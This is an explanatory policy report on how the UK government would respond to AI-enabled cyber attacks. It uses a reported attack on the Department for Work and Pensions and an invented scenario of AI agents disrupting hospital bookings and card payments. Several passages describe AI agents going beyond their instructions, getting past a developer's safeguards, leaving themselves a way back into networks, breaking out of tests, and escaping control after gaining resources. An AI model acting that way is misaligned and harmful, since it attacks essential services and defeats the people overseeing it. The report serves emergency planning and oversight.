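Britain had something close to a fast AI emergency in November 2026, when attackers gained access to computer systems at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. The DWP detected the attack on the night of 26 November and took a range of online services offline as a precaution, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). By the next day, the prime minister's office had found no evidence that anyone had targeted other departments.

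### What happened at the DWP

Four days after the detection, Andy Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the attack pointed to AI tools. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, also blamed AI tools but would not name an attacker, because attribution would take time (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). The government did not say whether human hackers had used AI or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Officials may know more than they have published, but a minister could not identify which AI system to switch off from the speed of an attack alone.

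Universal credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online after six days, while online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still down (AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026)). Regular payments continued throughout. The DWP moved 1,400 staff to answering phones, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*. By 3 December it had still not estimated the cost, a minister told an MP in a written answer (Snowden and Greenwood's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)).

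Ministers do not appear to have used any emergency power. The DWP controls its own computers, so it did not need a statute to switch them off. Emergency regulations would have had to go before Parliament, so ministers evidently made none. A national security notice would be secret, but the government hardly needs one to instruct its own department. The duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours was not yet law, and might not have covered the DWP anyway. The Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill committing the government to review whether the rules should cover its own services.

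British supermarkets fared better a few weeks earlier because they had been warned. They diverted IT staff to fix a flaw in refrigeration systems that had come to light in late October, while hackers spoiled food at hundreds of shops elsewhere in Europe (Ingham, 2026, *Tens of thousands of UK fridges secured from hackers in secret drive*). Some British meat suppliers still reported that their fridges had warmed up overnight. Supermarkets already wanted to protect their food, so the warning was probably more useful to them than an order would have been.

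### Who would take charge

*The Amber Book* (UK government, 2025) is the government's manual for national crises. Normally one department leads the response, and ministers and officials from across government meet in COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. In the most catastrophic crises, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response, while a lead department still deals with the main impact (Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*).

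The health department, the Treasury or the Cabinet Office could lead the response to an attack on hospitals and payments. When it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which to choose and coordinates the response until there is a decision, according to the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*.

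The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts cyber attacks into six categories. The most serious, a national cyber emergency, involves sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Ministers and COBR then lead the response. The NCSC coordinates the technical work and advises the victim, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

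The role of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is less settled. On 12 October 2026, six weeks before the DWP attack, Narayan told Parliament that the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are involved in the work. The Cabinet Office said that such an incident could move "quicker and wider" than the ones governments are designed to handle, and that dealing with it would take new expertise.

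Since then Burnham has announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, alongside an existing AI taskforce under Lord Vallance. Both seem meant more for policy than for running an emergency. The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, after several delays.

### A hypothetical attack on hospitals and payments

The following case is invented. At 9am on a Tuesday in January 2027, AI agents start disrupting a company that processes card payments and hospital bookings in several English regions. Each agent consists of a program that takes actions and a model that chooses them. The attacker runs some of the programs on servers rented under a false name in a British data centre, and others on rented servers abroad. They all use a closed model that an American developer runs on its own computers in Virginia. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has not taken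 effect.

**Hour 1.** At 10am, hospital staff know that bookings have failed, but many suspect a faulty update. The payment company sees a rise in declined cards. Neither knows about the other's problem. The data centre operator sees a paying customer sending a lot of traffic. The developer may have an automatic alert about a few unusual accounts, but it is 2am in California.

So far, only each organisation's own IT staff are in charge. They can disconnect their systems and ask the NCSC for help, though existing rules give a hospital trust up to 72 hours to report the incident. A minister could in theory use the Civil Contingencies Act, but would not know whom to give an order to. Shutting down the booking systems would only complete the disruption the attacker started.

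**Hour 6.** AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that a capable agent could be inside another network by 3pm. The NCSC has now had several reports and noticed that some of the hostile traffic comes from the same British data centre. It suspects AI because of the speed of the attack. COBR meets, and the Cabinet Office recommends a lead department.

The quickest step is to phone the data centre. The operator would probably agree to disconnect the attacker's servers, since a customer who attacks hospitals has broken its contract. The operator might hesitate if other customers share the same machines and could sue.

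A call to the American developer could achieve more. If the developer suspends the attacker's accounts, the agents can no longer use its model in any country, at least until the attacker opens new accounts or finds another model. But the NCSC has to know which model the agents use, and whom to call at the developer when it is 7am in California.

If the data centre refuses, ministers can make emergency regulations or have Ofcom suspend its connections. The lead department drafts the regulations and the Cabinet Office coordinates them, according to the appendices to the UK government's *The Amber Book*. If the prime minister has not yet chosen a lead department, it may be unclear who should start drafting. The regulations or the suspension would stop the agents on the British servers, but not the ones abroad.

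**Day 1.** On Wednesday morning the British servers are offline and the developer has suspended dozens of accounts. The attack slowed overnight, then picked up again from abroad, because the attacker had an open-weight model ready as a replacement. The NCSC is now confident that agents are involved, but cannot tell whether a person is still directing them. A criminal might stop if paid a ransom, but agents that have gone beyond their instructions might carry on even if the police arrest whoever started them.

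AISI can help by giving the same models a similar task in a simulation and watching what they do next. It would have a head start if it had tested the American model before release. If the developer or the White House had withheld the model, AISI's staff would be learning about it during the emergency, perhaps using a version with safety filters they could not remove.

Ministers can order hospitals and banks to disconnect from affected suppliers, and tell banks how to keep payments going. They have little practical power over the developer, but the US government has more, as its order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. A similar order now would not affect the open-weight model, and it could take away a tool that British defenders were using to find weaknesses in their own networks.

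**Day 7.** Ministers made emergency regulations on the first afternoon and laid them before Parliament the next day, so both Houses must approve them by tonight. The lead department is now managing the recovery, and staff are taking bookings by telephone. Judging by the DWP, only some online services will be back.

Before reconnecting a system, engineers have to be sure that the agents have not left themselves a way back in, and no order can speed up that work. The data centre has kept copies of the attacker's servers, as the regulations required. The developer holds records of the prompts the agents sent to its model and the model's outputs. Investigators can request these records, and the police may be able to demand some of them under an agreement between Britain and the United States on data in serious criminal cases, which was signed in 2019 and took effect in 2022.

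**Day 30.** The regulations lapsed last night, and ministers would struggle to justify new ones if bookings and payments are working.

The developer has no general duty to tell the British government how the agents got past its safeguards. Hospitals that escaped the attack may not find out either. KBY Technologies reported that McFadden would not promise full disclosure about the DWP attack because too much detail could help future attackers. That is a fair reason to keep details from the public, but the NCSC would still need a private way to pass them to other possible victims.

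### The same attack under two new laws

Suppose that Parliament has passed the House of Lords version of the last-resort powers, ministers have made the regulations, and data centres have installed the equipment and practised using it. Suppose also that developers must report serious incidents and near misses within 24 hours of learning about them.

| Time | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
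| Before the attack | If the developer has seen its agents behave this way in a test, it has reported it, and the NCSC can warn hospitals | There is no warning if the developer missed the behaviour |
| Hour 1 | Almost nothing | Nobody has connected the failures or identified AI as the cause |
| Hour 6 | The minister has a secure line to the data centre, whose staff have practised isolating a customer | The agents abroad keep running |
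| Day 1 | The developer owes a report by mid-afternoon | The attacker can still switch to an open-weight model |
| Day 7 | The minister must give Parliament reasons for any shutdown | Hospitals need as long to check and restore their systems |
| Day 30 | The data centre operator must report on the incident before restarting | The developer's computers are still in Virginia |

The biggest possible gain would come from warning hospitals before the attack. With three weeks' notice, they could fix a weakness as the supermarkets did. The developer would first have to recognise a near miss and report it, and the NCSC would have to turn the report into advice that a busy hospital could follow.

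The order would probably change less. The data centre was likely to cooperate by telephone anyway, so the secure line and the exercises might save an hour or two, though that could be enough to protect another hospital.

The last-resort powers would also work poorly against this attack. The Lords version lets a minister order the shutdown of a particular AI system only if it is in wide use. The attacker's agents are private, and the American model behind them is in wide use but runs abroad. A court might treat the agents and the model as one system, but a minister could not count on that at hour 6. Otherwise, the minister would have to use the clause to shut the whole data centre, which would cut off any hospital records it held. Emergency regulations under the older, general Act could apply to the attacker's servers alone, so that Act might be the better tool even after Parliament had passed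 a special one.

### Whether the shortage is of power, information, means or practice

The main study of this kind of preparedness is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND. It covers loss of control rather than criminals using AI as a tool, so it applies only partly to what ministers have described at the DWP. It also came out a year before the summer of 2026, when agents at several organisations went beyond their instructions.

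Responders in the invented case most clearly lacked information, and there is good evidence of the same shortage in real life. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited outside checks. They recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and keep track of computing resources. A record of who rents large numbers of servers might have helped the NCSC at hour 6, though an attacker could have got round it by using a false name.

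The government has general thresholds for crises. According to the Food Standards Agency's plan for major incidents, the Cabinet Office decides whether central government should coordinate a response, after consulting No 10 and the lead department. The government's update on its reply to the Covid-19 inquiry describes planning for each catastrophic risk, including when the Cabinet Office gets involved. A large cyber attack fits that planning easily, but a loss of control over AI may not, because the government classes AI as a chronic risk.

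Whether the technical means are lacking depends on the kind of incident. The NCSC says recent AI-assisted attacks have not exploited new kinds of weakness, and that organisations mainly need to do the basics. Its head, Richard Horne, blamed underinvestment for leaving critical systems vulnerable (Harding, 2026, *UK cyber chief warns 'upgrade your tech defences' after supermarket hacks*). In January the government admitted that it could not meet its target of protecting all its organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030, Martin reported. So for attacks of this kind, the means mostly exist, but public bodies have not put them in place.

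There may be no way to stop a system that nobody controls. Somani and colleagues warned that firewalls and malware detection might be insufficient, and that containment could fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. AISI wrote in its November letter to Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Parliament cannot fix these limitations by creating a power to give orders, but it could require developers to do more of the research on safety methods.

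The DWP kept paying people and found 1,400 staff to answer its telephones, which suggests that somebody had planned for the loss of its websites. Planning for AI agents is much less advanced. In the October statement, Narayan promised a plan but did not mention an exercise. Somani and colleagues wanted developers to have clear procedures for escalating an incident and to rehearse them regularly. An exercise would also show the government whether it had a working telephone number for each developer's night staff. Having those numbers costs almost nothing, and six hours into an incident they could matter more than a new offence.

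There is less evidence that a lack of legal power would delay the response on the first day. No minister appears to have said that a missing power slowed the response to the DWP attack, and in the invented case emergency regulations covered almost everything in Britain that an order could usefully change. The legal question would be more urgent if a data centre refused to cooperate or feared being sued by its customers. But the government's powers are much weaker before an attack, because a developer that has seen its agents break out of a test has no general duty to tell anyone.
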